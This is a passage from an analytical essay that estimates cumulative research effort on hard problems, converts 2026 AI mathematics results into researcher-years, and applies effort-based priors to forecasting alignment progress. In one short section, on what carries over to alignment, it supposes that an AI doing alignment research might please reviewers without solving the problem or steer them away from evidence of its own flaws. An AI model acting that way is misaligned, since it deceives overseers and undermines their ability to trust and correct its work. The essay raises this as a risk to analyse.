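New papers were also less likely to disrupt earlier work. A paper disrupts earlier work when later authors cite the paper but not the work it built on. The table gives the shares Chu and Evans estimated and the number of papers each share implies.

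| Papers per year | Disruptive papers | Papers in the most disruptive 5% of the whole data set |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49%, or 490 | 8.8%, or 88 |
| 10,000 | 27%, or 2,700 | 3.6%, or 360 |
| 100,000 | 13%, or 13,000 | 0.6%, or 600 |

As a field publishes more papers, the share that are disruptive falls steeply, but the number still rises. A field with a hundred times as many papers produces about 27 times as many disruptive ones and 7 times as many highly disruptive ones. If we measured progress by the number of disruptive papers and used the total number of papers as a proxy for the number of researchers, λ would be about 0.7, or about 0.4 if we counted only the highly disruptive papers.

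This is a rough way to estimate λ, because citations measure progress only indirectly. A field might keep citing the same papers because they are correct. Large fields also tend to be old, and an old field may have settled on a canon for reasons unrelated to its size. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans controlled for the calendar year and for fixed differences between subjects. With these controls, a tenfold increase in papers raised the year-to-year correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. The unadjusted figures imply an increase of about 0.25, so the controls remove nearly two thirds of the apparent effect of size.

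The finding matters little for a conjecture with twenty people working on it. It matters more for the tens of thousands of academics whose research might help alignment indirectly, because an important result could easily go unnoticed among their papers.

### Work that has to happen in sequence

Nate Soares of MIRI argues that alignment researchers do not seem to "stack". If they did, four times as many skilled researchers would finish the job in about a quarter of the time. He observes that each new person with the vision to lead research tends to set off in a new direction. For example, he thinks Paul Christiano's programme does nothing to speed up Eliezer Yudkowsky's, and that adding John Wentworth barely helps either. Assistants and operational support might make one leader twice as fast. Soares reports that he has tried several ways of getting leaders to work in the same direction, and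 that all of them failed.

He doesn't regard this as a fault in the field. The space of possible approaches is very large, and few people have an intuition that could guide them to a solution, so two people who do will rarely have the same one. But when people pursue different approaches, recruiting more of them may not save much time. In a toy model that he calls crappy, every approach succeeds after exactly 30 years of study, so the solution arrives 30 years after the first person starts, however many others join.

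Soares also argues that some of the work must be done in sequence. In his example, a problem needs 1,000 person-years of work. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year pieces, and the other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years of sequential work. With 180 people on the five-year pieces and one person on each long piece, the group would complete 920 person-years in the first five years but would still need another 20 years to solve the problem.

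He thinks studying the behaviour of existing AI systems is mostly parallel work, because many people can make observations at once. Theory is more sequential, because a field may have to train a generation in a flawed framework before some of them know enough to replace it. He thinks alignment might need several such rounds. Ben Gunby made a similar point about the tools missing for the Collatz conjecture.

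In the strongest reply, a reader changed one assumption in the 30-year model. If the time each approach takes is random, with an average of 30 years and a constant chance of success each year, then *n* independent researchers can expect the first success after 30/*n* years. That is as fast as if their work had added up perfectly, even though nobody helped anyone else. Another reader argued similarly that most directions probably lead nowhere, so more people improve the odds that someone is on a good one.

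This reply works only if an approach can succeed early. Suppose each approach takes at least 20 years, plus a random further time that averages 10. On average, one researcher would need 30 years, and ten working separately would have their first success after 21. Soares acknowledged that approaches differ in length and that more people help somewhat, so the disagreement is about the minimum time an approach takes.

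Other readers questioned whether the lack of stacking is inherent in the problem. One blamed the culture of the online forums where much of this work appears, which rewards people for inventing their own formalism, while academic journals push authors to build on earlier results. Another noted that a good researcher isn't necessarily a good project manager, so a few failed attempts at coordination are weak evidence that it cannot work. A third pointed out that newcomers can learn from what earlier researchers tried, including their failures, and make progress more directly.

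Soares's evidence is his own experience with a handful of research leaders, most of them theorists. It supports a low λ for foundational theory much better than for the rest of alignment. Machine learning has advanced largely through experiments that many people can run at once, and one reader doubted that safety work would need decades of conceptual preparation when capabilities work had not. Still, Soares identifies a limit that the research model leaves out, since even with λ at 0.5 the model allows any pace of progress if enough people join.

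Trammell makes the same criticism of the standard growth models. No number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to test one improvement before designing the next. He proposes adding a ceiling on how much effort people can use at once, which rises as they develop better ways to divide and combine work. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually limited progress more than this ceiling has, but the ceiling has barely been studied.

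### Why Apollo could use so many people

Apollo's managers could use so many people because they could divide the work. One group could improve a fuel valve while another worked on a guidance computer, as long as they agreed on how the parts would fit together.

In the model, if 10,000 people work on one indivisible problem and λ is 0.5, they progress 100 times as fast as one person. If the problem can instead be split into 100 independent parts, with 100 people on each, each part progresses 10 times as fast as it would with one person, and total progress is 1,000 times as fast as one person's. Adding teams can therefore bring a large return even when λ within each team is low.

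Nobody found a comparable way to divide the work on the final proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Wiles spent seven years on it, and it isn't obvious how a hundred colleagues could have shared that work.

A large workforce does not prove that people can divide a problem usefully. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* quotes an assessment that tens of thousands of brain researchers publish thousands of papers a year, but that no major conceptual innovation in the overall understanding of the brain has appeared for over half a century. Apollo is also a favourable example because it succeeded. One of Soares's readers said that concentrated efforts by brilliant people had been incredibly successful, and another responded with a list of programmes that took a lot of work and failed, including the Orion nuclear rocket, the X-33 spaceplane and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project.

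### Comparing an old problem with a young one

If researchers duplicate work or have to wait for one another, a large group working for a short time achieves less per researcher-year than a small group working for a long time. A plain total of researcher-years then makes a young, crowded problem look further along than it is. Better tools from outside the field make the total understate progress on a young problem relative to an old one, because much of the work on the old problem was done without them.

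Whether the loss of easy discoveries biases the comparison depends on whether problems share a supply of them. If each problem has its own supply, φ creates no bias, because two problems with equal totals of *R* to the power λ will have used up their supplies equally. If the whole field shares one supply, recent researcher-years are worth less, and the plain total again overstates the work done on the young problem relative to the older one.

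The table applies these corrections to four of the narrower estimates. Each entry is the number of years one person working alone would need to make the same progress. The Riemann hypothesis row assumes 20 FTE in 2026 and 1% annual growth, and the alignment row assumes 604 FTE in 2025 and 21% annual growth since 2000. The P versus NP row assumes effort was spread evenly over time, and the rocketry row assumes it was spread evenly within each main period. The last column also assumes that tools improve everyone's productivity by 2% a year, and measures all work at today's productivity.

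| Problem | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.5 and better tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocketry through Apollo | 600,000 | 50,000 | 4,000 | 1,100 |
| AI alignment, technical organisations | 3,100 | 830 | 230 | 200 |
| P versus NP, upper limit | 3,000 | 1,100 | 400 | 250 |
| Riemann hypothesis, human work | 1,600 | 900 | 500 | 180 |

By a plain count of researcher-years, alignment has had about twice as much work as the Riemann hypothesis. With λ at 0.5, it has had less than half as much, because so much of the alignment work was done at the same time. Allowing for better tools makes the two roughly equal.

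Rocketry stays first throughout, but its lead over the Riemann hypothesis shrinks from about 375 times to between six and eight times when λ is 0.5. The calculation surely shrinks the lead too much, because it treats Apollo as one indivisible problem. A fairer comparison would use a higher λ for rocketry than for a conjecture, but nobody has measured λ for either.

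## What changes when AI systems do the work

The corrections for crowding, duplicated work and better tools all apply to work done by people. In 2026, AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. A count of human researcher-years leaves out the AI systems' work, and including it requires a way to convert that work into human researcher-years. The new results also bear on the older question of whether a problem that has taken people a lot of effort is hard for AI systems too.

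### The 2026 results and their denominators

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes this as the first historically significant proof from an AI model. Ten more advances followed on August 1, on problems where there had been no progress on the main result for at least a decade. OpenAI put the cost of each at under $2,000, but Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving.

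OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given its model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9.3% of the problems. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026), OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 5.9% of those posed. It counts another 27% as solved in special cases. By October 10, 42% of the results had a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics.

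In most cases, one agent received one prompt, according to a Scientific American report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

djbinder started from a fixed list instead, ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The AI Impacts curve, with its 0.6% chance per problem per year, would have predicted about 0.3 in those six months. Still, "most-discussed" doesn't mean "most worked on", since many papers mention a conjecture only to assume it.

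Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports that the proof Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November takes up more than 250,000 pages and that he published millions of lines of Lean code to verify it. A single success can show that a problem was within reach, but it doesn't give a success rate, because it doesn't show how many equally famous problems the same method would fail on.

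Counting only unresolved problems can also hide progress when the list is growing. Willems, who tracks a database of Erdős problems, found that the resolved share rose from 35.5% to 47.2% while the number of unresolved problems went from 640 to 645. These figures imply that about 224 more problems were resolved, but the database also grew by 229.

### Did the problems with more human work hold out longer?

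A lack of earlier work on the problems doesn't explain the October release, though it was a plausible explanation for many of the easier Erdős problems that AI solved. *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event* (Häggström, 2026) lists five of the release's results in percolation theory, which studies how connections spread through a random network. Häggström had put a lot of effort into these problems in the 1990s and early 2000s and failed to solve them.

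The model also did no worse on important problems. Leech and colleagues found that its results covered 90 of the problems in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), a ranking based on language models' judgments of which problem in a pair matters more. If OpenAI posed all 500, the model had results on 18% of them, compared with 8% (282) of the remaining 3,500. If OpenAI posed only some of the 500, the gap is wider.

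This is weak evidence about effort, because importance isn't the same as past effort, and language models did the ranking. OpenAI may also have spent more computing on famous problems, as it did in at least one case, a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function lie on the line with real part 1/2, and the October paper proved that none has a real part above 7/8. OpenAI said this result didn't come from its standard procedure, so it probably took far more than three hours.

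But important problems might be easier for a model because they attract more enabling work, and a model that has learned from that literature can combine techniques that no single person knows. In that case, a long record of human effort would be a sign that the obvious approaches fail, but it would also leave more material for the next attempt.

Experts misjudged how far away some results were. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had thought of the partial Riemann result as complete science fiction. So a mathematician's guess that a problem needs another thousand researcher-years may mostly reflect the methods that mathematicians know.

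### Epoch AI's ratings as a test

A better test would record human effort before an AI tries the problem. Epoch AI designed *FrontierMath: Open Problems* partly for this purpose. It began with 14 problems and had grown to 50 by the end of July 2026. The mathematicians who contributed each problem estimated how many people had seriously tried it. Their estimates ranged from 2–4 to 50–100.

Contributors also guessed how long the person best placed to solve the problem would need, working full time, to have a 50% chance of success. Their answers ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. They generally emphasised that these guesses were quite possibly no better than noise, though Epoch AI thinks a range this wide contains at least a bit of information.

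The number of attempts measures past work, while the time guess is about future work by one ideal person. Neither rating is in researcher-years, but the number of attempts can be roughly converted. If a serious attempt takes three months of full-time work, 2–4 people have spent 0.5 to 1 researcher-year and 50–100 people have spent 12.5 to 25. Even the most heavily attempted problem in the benchmark would then have received a small fraction of the 960–1,600 researcher-years estimated for the Riemann hypothesis. An AI could therefore solve every problem in the benchmark without showing much about problems on which people have spent thousands of researcher-years.

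If human effort predicts difficulty for AI, the solved problems should have lower ratings than the unsolved ones. Checking this requires the ratings of individual problems, not just the ranges for the whole set, and even those need careful interpretation because the set keeps changing. In March 2026, Epoch AI removed a problem that an AI had already solved, after deciding that a solution would not be publishable in its own right. In July, it removed another for not being notable enough, and two more because their checking programs could not reliably identify a correct answer. One of those two was to find a way to tell whether a knot can be undone by a single crossing change, which its contributor had rated a potential breakthrough.

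Removing easy problems that an AI has solved raises the average rating of the remaining solved problems, which would hide part of any link between low effort and AI success. A fair comparison would include every problem that had a valid checking program, even those that turned out to be dull.

It is also not always clear who solved a problem. One problem was to find a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular set of symmetries, the Mathieu group M23. Its contributor rated a solution a major advance, the third of the benchmark's four levels. When a group of mathematicians using AI found one in August 2026, Epoch AI at first recorded it as a human solution. One author had written that it would be practically impossible to separate the human and AI reasoning sharply.

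The next day, Epoch AI provisionally credited AI with constructing a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of plus and minus ones whose rows are mutually perpendicular. Three people and Claude had worked on it as a team. In September, Epoch AI added a "human + AI" label for problems that people solved by directing an AI step by step and would probably not have solved otherwise. When a comparison needs just two categories, it recommends counting these as AI solutions. An effort count can't attribute them to AI alone, because the people directing the AI also spent time on the problem.

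### Three exchange rates

If *H* is human effort in researcher-years and *L* is AI labour in some other unit, the combined effort is

$$E = H + xL$$

where *x* is the number of researcher-years that one unit of AI labour is worth. The obvious candidates for that unit are the hours an AI runs, the money it costs and the human time it replaces.

The October release shows how much these can differ. OpenAI's three-hour average covers the results it published, not the failures. If all 4,000 attempts took three hours each, they took 12,000 hours in total, or six working years of 2,000 hours. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that three hours cost $100 to $1,000, so 4,000 attempts would cost $400,000 to $4 million. At the $200,000 per mathematician-year that MacIver used for the Collatz conjecture, that money would pay for 2 to 20 mathematician-years.

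To estimate the human time replaced, suppose each of the 234 full solutions would have taken the best-placed mathematician between one week and ten years, the extremes of Epoch AI's ratings. Epoch AI rated different problems from OpenAI's, so this range only illustrates how widely the estimate could vary.

| Unit | Calculation | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| Hours run | 4,000 attempts × 3 hours ÷ 2,000 | 6 |
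| Cost | 4,000 attempts × $100–$1,000 ÷ $200,000 | 2–20 |
| Human time replaced | 234 solutions × one week to ten years | 4.5–2,340 |

The total hours depend on how long the failed attempts ran, and these were more than 90% of all attempts. A model that finds a proof can stop, but one that doesn't may run until it reaches a limit. If failed attempts took 30 hours each, the total would be about 110,000 hours, or 55 working years. That is still less than three months of work for each of the 372 results.

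An hour of AI time is also very unlike an hour of a mathematician's time. Leech and colleagues put three hours of AI time at very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. That is 750,000 to 15 million words, at about three quarters of a word per token. The AI wasn't cheap by the hour, since their cost estimate works out at $33 to $333 an hour and MacIver's mathematician costs $100. If it saved money, it was because each result took so few hours.

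Cost is easy to compare with budgets because both are in dollars, but prices change. If the price of computing halves, the same proof counts as half as much effort. Companies also choose which price to use. OpenAI calculated its August figure of under $2,000 at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, although an unreleased version of a different model had done the work. At MacIver's rate, $2,000 pays a mathematician for about two days. Willison reports that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens looking for weaknesses in cryptography, which would pay a mathematician for half a year.

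Hours and cost can also give very different estimates. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. If every agent ran the whole time, they worked 880,000 hours, or 440 working years. But TechSpot reported that the computing cost millions of dollars, and $5 million would pay for only 25 mathematician-years. Because the agents worked at the same time, the estimate based on hours also has to be adjusted for crowding. With λ at 0.5, the 440 years are equivalent to about 4.4 years of work by a single agent.

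Human time replaced is the measure closest to what people usually want to know, but it is the hardest to use because it is unknown for any problem that an AI solved first. It is also circular as a test of difficulty. If we measure the AI's work by the estimated human effort for a problem, harder problems will always appear to have taken more AI work.

For most purposes, reporting human and AI labour separately, as in "1,600 researcher-years and 12,000 AI hours", is better than adding them. A single total is more convenient, but separate figures let readers choose their own rate for converting AI hours into researcher-years.

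### The human work before and after

All three exchange rates leave out the human work that an AI result builds on. Proofs and Prompts quotes the mathematician Roman Sauer, whose favourite technique replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. He used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, which Hannah Alpert extended in a later paper. He was stunned that both papers appear in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, in his view, could not be further apart.

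Counting the effort behind this proof requires deciding which earlier work to include, as with Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof took three hours of computing, but it relied on earlier work by Sauer, Braun and Alpert. A total that includes the elliptic-curve theory behind Wiles's proof should also include the papers behind an AI proof. Arguably, it should also include a share of the work of building the model, though people use that model for thousands of other problems.

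Epoch AI plans to attach a caveat when most of an AI's solution turns out to come from an existing result that the people who tried the problem didn't know about. That would make the AI's success less impressive. It would also mean that the problem's remaining difficulty was smaller than its history suggested, because people needed to find that result rather than spend many more years on the problem.

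People also have work to do after a proof appears. Mathematicians substantially improved on the unit distance result within weeks. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 sets of results, they could use them in many new ways. Understanding a proof can take a very long time. Computers checked the Lean version of the Riemann proof in under 48 hours, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, but a mathematician who read 20 pages a day, 200 days a year, would need more than 60 years to read the proof's 250,000 pages.

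Whether that reading counts as effort on the problem depends on the purpose of the solution. The 48 hours are enough to find out whether the hypothesis is true, but understanding why it is true may take many researcher-years. A shorter proof would reduce that number.

### What carries over to alignment

These successes came in a field where results are unusually easy to check. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, argues that OpenAI released too little information to show whether its system would work outside mathematics. He writes that the system could be a step towards general intelligence, or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data in a field where a computer can verify the answers.

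Epoch AI is more hopeful about what such results can show. Solving problems that resisted serious human effort may require "research taste", the ability to choose promising directions and notice the right patterns. AI systems that have it in mathematics may also have it in other fields. But Epoch acknowledges that mathematics could turn out to be like chess or Go, where formal rules make the task unusually easy for a machine. Its benchmark can't settle this, because it includes only problems whose answers a program can check, and these may not require much theory-building.

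Some alignment research resembles mathematics in this respect. If researchers can already detect a bad behaviour, an AI agent can try hundreds of ways to train it away and measure which works. Agent foundations produces theorems about ideal agents, which Lean can check like any other theorem. Only a few hundred researcher-years have gone into that kind of theory, so even a modest amount of useful AI labour could exceed all the human work so far.

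A proof checker can't verify that a theorem states the intended problem, though. Leech and colleagues noted that, four days after the October release, nobody had confirmed that the Lean problem statements matched the original problems. Checking this is manageable for most of mathematics because the original statement is precise, but in alignment, finding a precise statement is a large part of the problem. An agent could prove that a system is "safe" under a definition that omits the way the system would fail.

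People have to judge the work outside the checkable parts, and small error rates in their judgments matter a lot. Suppose agents produce 1,000 alignment results, of which 100 are sound. If reviewers accept 90% of the sound results and 10% of the 900 unsound ones, they accept 90 of each, so half of the accepted results are unsound.

The errors may not be random either. Hubinger's description of alignment includes making sure that a model behaves well for the right reasons, which may not be true of an AI that does alignment research. It could produce work that pleases reviewers without solving the problem, or steer them away from evidence of its own flaws.

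Reviewing also limits how much AI labour can help. If AI does a share *s* of the work in negligible time and people still do the rest, progress speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

If AI does 80% of the work (*s* = 80%), the roughly 600 full-time equivalent staff at technical alignment organisations could do the work of 3,000, a factor of 5. Running ten times as many agents would not raise this factor, because people would still be doing the other 20%. If AI also took over three quarters of that 20%, the factor would rise to 20. Most of the gain may therefore depend on whether people can safely hand over the checking.

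There is a fair argument for counting AI labour at full value anyway, because cumulative effort includes human work that failed. The count for Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, includes unsuccessful attempts since 1900 in full. Leaving out an agent's failed hours while including a person's would make AI look more productive than it is.

A researcher who takes a wrong turn usually learns from it, tells colleagues, and may write a paper explaining why the approach can't work. An agent's failed run adds much less to what the field knows if nobody reads it. Copies of one model may also repeat the same mistake thousands of times, so they might explore little more in a million failed hours than in the first thousand.

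Counting AI hours at full value would also let a company buy cumulative effort without making any progress. The technical organisations in McAleese's survey had done about 3,100 researcher-years of work by 2025, or 6.2 million hours. At $33 to $333 an hour, an AI company could match that total for $0.2 billion to $2.1 billion, even if no person checked any of the results. A count of AI results that passed checking would be harder to inflate, although it would measure progress rather than effort.

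## Whether effort-based priors change forecasts of alignment progress

Past effort helps forecast success only if a rule connects effort to the chance of success. In 2021 Davidson developed such a rule in detail to estimate when researchers would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. He asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and had since heard only how much people were putting into it and that they hadn't yet succeeded. He deliberately left out what AI systems could already do.

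### Davidson's model

The model divides the work into *trials*, units of input that might each bring success. In the simplest version, a trial is a calendar year. Every trial has the same unknown chance of success. The forecaster starts with a *first-trial probability* of 1/*N* and, after *n* failures, estimates the next trial's chance of success as 1/(*N* + *n*).

To get the chance of success within the next *m* trials, multiply together the chances that each one fails and subtract the result from 1. Nearly all the terms cancel, leaving

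$$P = 1 - \frac{N+n-1}{N+n+m-1} = \frac{m}{N+n+m-1} \approx \frac{m}{N+n+m}$$

Before any work has begun, *n* is zero, and success within the first *N* trials is about as likely as not. If each trial is a year and the first has a 1/100 chance of success, the odds of success are therefore even within about a century.

Laplace's rule of succession is the same model with *N* set to 2. Applied to AGI, it would have given the researchers of 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% in their first ten. If each trial were a month, the ten-year figure would be 99%. Davidson wanted a prior that reflected how rarely ambitious research projects succeed in their first year, and his central estimate for *N* was 300. After 64 failed years by 2020, this gave about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

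Davidson then replaced years with effort, defining a trial as a 1% rise in cumulative researcher-years. A field growing at a steady rate goes through the same number of trials every year, and a faster-growing field goes through more. He assumed that his calendar-year estimate suited a field growing at 4.3% a year, the long-run average for US research and development. At that rate there are about 4.2 trials a year, so a first-trial probability of 1/300 per year becomes about 1/1,270 per trial.

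AI research was growing at about 11% a year, which makes about 10.5 trials a year. That comes to 671 failed trials by 2020 and 168 more by 2036, so

$$P \approx \frac{168}{1{,}270 + 671 + 168} \approx 8\%$$

Faster growth gives researchers about two and a half times as many trials, but it only doubles the chance of success because there have also been more failures. Davidson's sources put the field's growth at 3% to 21% a year, which would give answers from about 3% to 11%. If he had taken 8.6% as the typical growth rate, which is at the high end for individual fields, his central estimate would have been 5%.

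### Why he counts percentages

A simpler effort-based prior would treat each researcher-year as one trial. Davidson rejects this because past failures would lower the forecast too little in a growing field. If effort kept growing exponentially, each year would contain so many more trials than the years before it that, even after a thousand years of failure, the model would assign the following year as high a probability of success as ever. It would also concentrate probability in a narrow range of years, making success after 50 years look much more likely than after 30 or 70. Davidson considers that much precision unreasonable because he doesn't know even the order of magnitude of the effort AGI requires.

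Percentage rises also fit the growth model that economists use for research. If λ is 1 and φ is below 1, the stock of knowledge *A* depends on cumulative effort *E* as

$$A = kE^{1/(1-\varphi)}$$

where *k* is a constant. If φ is 0.5, for example, a 1% rise in effort always raises *A* by about 2%, whether the field has done a hundred researcher-years of work or a million. Davidson then assumes that every 1% rise in *A* has the same chance of producing AGI. He acknowledges that this is a substantial assumption.

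Crowding doesn't affect this calculation as long as growth is steady. If λ is 0.5, the number of trials per year halves both in AI research and in the typical field he compares it with.

### The objection that the first number is a guess

Critics usually object that the model's answer depends mostly on *N*, which nobody knows. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out that the framework depends very heavily on the first-trial probability, which Davidson based on a subjective selection of reference classes. Davidson agrees that this probability matters more than anything else in the model. With calendar-year trials, a first-trial probability of 1/50 gives a 12% chance of AGI by 2036, and 1/3,000 gives 0.5%.

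He had some evidence for his choice. Eleven ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved took a median of 75 years, but a list of successes makes research look too easy, so he adjusted for that. The AI Impacts study of mathematical conjectures suggested about 1/170. The conjectures were the best data he had, but he gave them the least weight because he doubted that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI. He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100 and thought others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

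The model still helps show where people disagree. Davidson found that the failure to build AGI by 2020 could not, by itself, justify a probability much below 5% for 2036. Anyone defending 1% had to argue that from the start AGI had looked centuries away.

Better data could narrow the range for *N*. Davidson suggested finding out how many researcher-years people had spent on other ambitious goals, but left this for later work. The estimates for steam-engine safety and rocketry are data of that kind, but they are far too few and differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

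Forecasters could also test the method on problems that get solved more often. NunoSempere, whose 206 conjectures were used to test Laplace's rule, suggested testing Davidson's approach the same way. Laplace's rule predicted, with 90% confidence, that mathematicians would solve 6 to 16 of the conjectures within three years and 11 to 24 within five. A result far outside those ranges would count against the rule, but less than it would if the conjectures were independent, because a single new tool can resolve many at once, as the AI proofs of 2026 showed in an extreme case.

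### The same calculation for alignment

Nobody has a good basis for choosing *N* for alignment, so the model can only illustrate here how much the choice between years and effort matters. If work began in 2001, as Dearnaley assumes, a ten-year forecast from 2026 has *n* = 25 and *m* = 10 when each trial is a calendar year. The effort-based version uses the 21% annual growth in McAleese's survey of technical organisations. One year at that rate contains as many 1% rises as 4.5 years at the typical 4.3%, so *n* becomes 113 and *m* becomes 45, both in years of typical growth.

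| First-trial probability | Chance by 2036, counting calendar years | Chance by 2036, counting percentage rises in effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1/30 | 15% | 24% |
| 1/100 | 7% | 18% |
| 1/300 | 3% | 10% |

Counting effort raises the chance in every row, and raises it most for someone who began by thinking the problem very hard. With *N* at 300, past failures barely change an already pessimistic view, so the extra trials in the coming decade more than triple the chance. With *N* at 30, the extra past failures offset more of the gain. The choice of *N* also matters less than before, since the highest chance in the last column is only about two and a half times the lowest.

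These figures assume that growth continues. With *N* at 100, the chance falls from 18% to 11% if the field stays at its 2026 size for the next decade, and rises to 27% if it grows at 50% a year. The calendar version gives 7% in all three cases.

The percentage version is hard to apply to the early years, because going from zero to one researcher-year is an infinite percentage increase. The calculation avoids this by assuming that cumulative effort has grown 21% a year since 2001. Given about 3,800 researcher-years in 2026, that growth rate implies about 33 before the period began, which is surely too many. If there had been only one, researchers would have gone through many more failed trials since then, and the 18% would fall to 13%.

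Davidson's full model also lets the forecaster decide how much to learn from failure. The chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*), where he calls *v* "virtual successes". A small *v* suits someone who was very unsure how hard the problem would be. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1, and the table uses 1. At 0.5, each failure counts double, and the middle row falls from 7% and 18% to 6% and 12%.

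Some people think alignment is impossible. Suppose a forecaster in 2001 gave a 10% probability to their being right and used the middle row otherwise. After 25 years without a solution, the effort version would raise that probability to 19% and lower the chance of a solution by 2036 to 14%. Under the calendar version, the lack of a solution is less surprising, so the probability that alignment is impossible would rise only to 12%.

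Alignment could also consist of several problems. Hubinger divides it into overseeing smarter systems and getting good behaviour for the right reasons. The chance of solving both by 2036 is only about 3% if both are unsolved, each has an 18% chance of being solved by then, and progress on one doesn't help with the other. Davidson found the same effect for AGI and warned that independence is an aggressive assumption. A better theory of how models form goals might help with both problems, which would bring the chance of solving both closer to 18%.

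A forecaster unsure whether to use years or effort can start with equal weight on both and update on the record so far. With *N* at 100, the calendar version gave a 20% chance of solving alignment by 2026, and the effort version gave 53%. The lack of a solution is therefore evidence for the calendar version, though not strong evidence, and raises its weight from 50% to 63%. The combined chance of a solution in the next ten years is then about 11%.

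### Why the Lindy rule gives such different answers

The Lindy rule, under which a problem has an even chance of lasting as long again, corresponds to setting *N* to zero in Davidson's formula. That leaves

$$P = \frac{m}{n+m}$$

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) corrects Laplace's rule, which gives different answers depending on how the forecaster divides time. For an event that has never happened, the correction gives this formula.

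A problem that has lasted 25 years has a 10/35, or 29%, chance of being solved in the next ten. Treating each percentage increase in effort as a trial gives the same result, because faster growth multiplies the numbers of past and future trials by the same factor. But the rule can also treat each researcher-year as a trial. At 21% annual growth, cumulative effort will be 6.7 times as large in 2036 as in 2026, so the problem has a 1/6.7, or 15%, chance of remaining unsolved and an 85% chance of being solved.

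The same rule applied to the same field gives 29% when measured in calendar time and 85% when measured in researcher-years. The next ten years make up 29% of the time from 2001 to 2036, but they will contain 85% of the researcher-years.

The higher figure is hard to believe. If the field had grown at 21% throughout, the absolute-effort version applied in 2006 would have given a 98% chance of solving alignment by 2026. The calendar version would have given 80%. That was also far too optimistic, but a single failure at 80% is much weaker evidence against a rule than one at 98%.

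Davidson criticises the Lindy rule for leaving out what people knew beforehand. A building that has stood for a month should be expected to last much more than another month, because most buildings do. The rule is reasonable only if something has already lasted far longer than anyone expected, but few people in 2001 could have been confident that alignment would take much less than 25 years. Even the 29% is therefore probably too high as a prior. With *v* at 1 and the same steady growth, no choice of *N* in Davidson's model gives a higher figure, whether the trials are years or percentage rises.

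One advantage of these rules over direct comparisons with past problems is that they can work with a poor headcount. If true effort on alignment was three times the recorded effort in every year, cumulative effort still grew by the same percentage, so Davidson's estimate stays at 18% and the Lindy rule in absolute effort stays at 85%.

The error no longer cancels once the forecaster compares alignment with another problem. Suppose someone thinks alignment will take 20,000 researcher-years because steam-engine safety took about that many. Dearnaley's range for the work so far is 3,600 to 27,000 researcher-years, which would put alignment anywhere from 18% done to already finished. An error in the steam-engine total would also change the forecast, and that total varies severalfold depending on how boiler inspectors are counted.

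An undercount that changes over time doesn't cancel out either. If McAleese's survey mainly misses people who joined AI companies recently, the field has grown faster than 21% a year. But this has little effect on Davidson's estimate, which would rise from 18% to 20% if cumulative effort had grown at 30% a year and continued to do so.

### A prior for problems of unknown size

Owen Cotton-Barratt models the effort a problem requires instead of the chance that each trial succeeds. In his model, a problem takes a fixed amount of effort, which researchers don't know in advance. They get nothing until they have spent that much, and then they solve the problem completely. The model is for cases where people are unsure even of the order of magnitude of that effort. As a rough test of whether it applies, no tenfold range of effort should contain more than 30% of the probability.

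For such cases, he suggests treating every doubling of effort as equally likely to reach the solution. If the lowest plausible difficulty is *x* and the highest is *y*, the chance of solving the problem by the time effort reaches *z* is

$$P(z) = \frac{\ln(z/x)}{\ln(y/x)}$$

If the problem is still unsolved at *z*, all difficulties below *z* are ruled out. The chance of a solution by some later total *z′* is then

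$$P = \frac{\ln(z'/z)}{\ln(y/z)}$$

Suppose that, before anyone started on alignment, the plausible amount of work needed to solve it ranged from 1,000 researcher-years to 3.5 million, which is about the published total for rocketry. Each tenfold range then contains 28% of the probability, which just passes Cotton-Barratt's test. If people have already spent 10,000 researcher-years and the field keeps growing at 21% a year, the total will be about 67,000 in ten years, and the chance of a solution by then is 33%.

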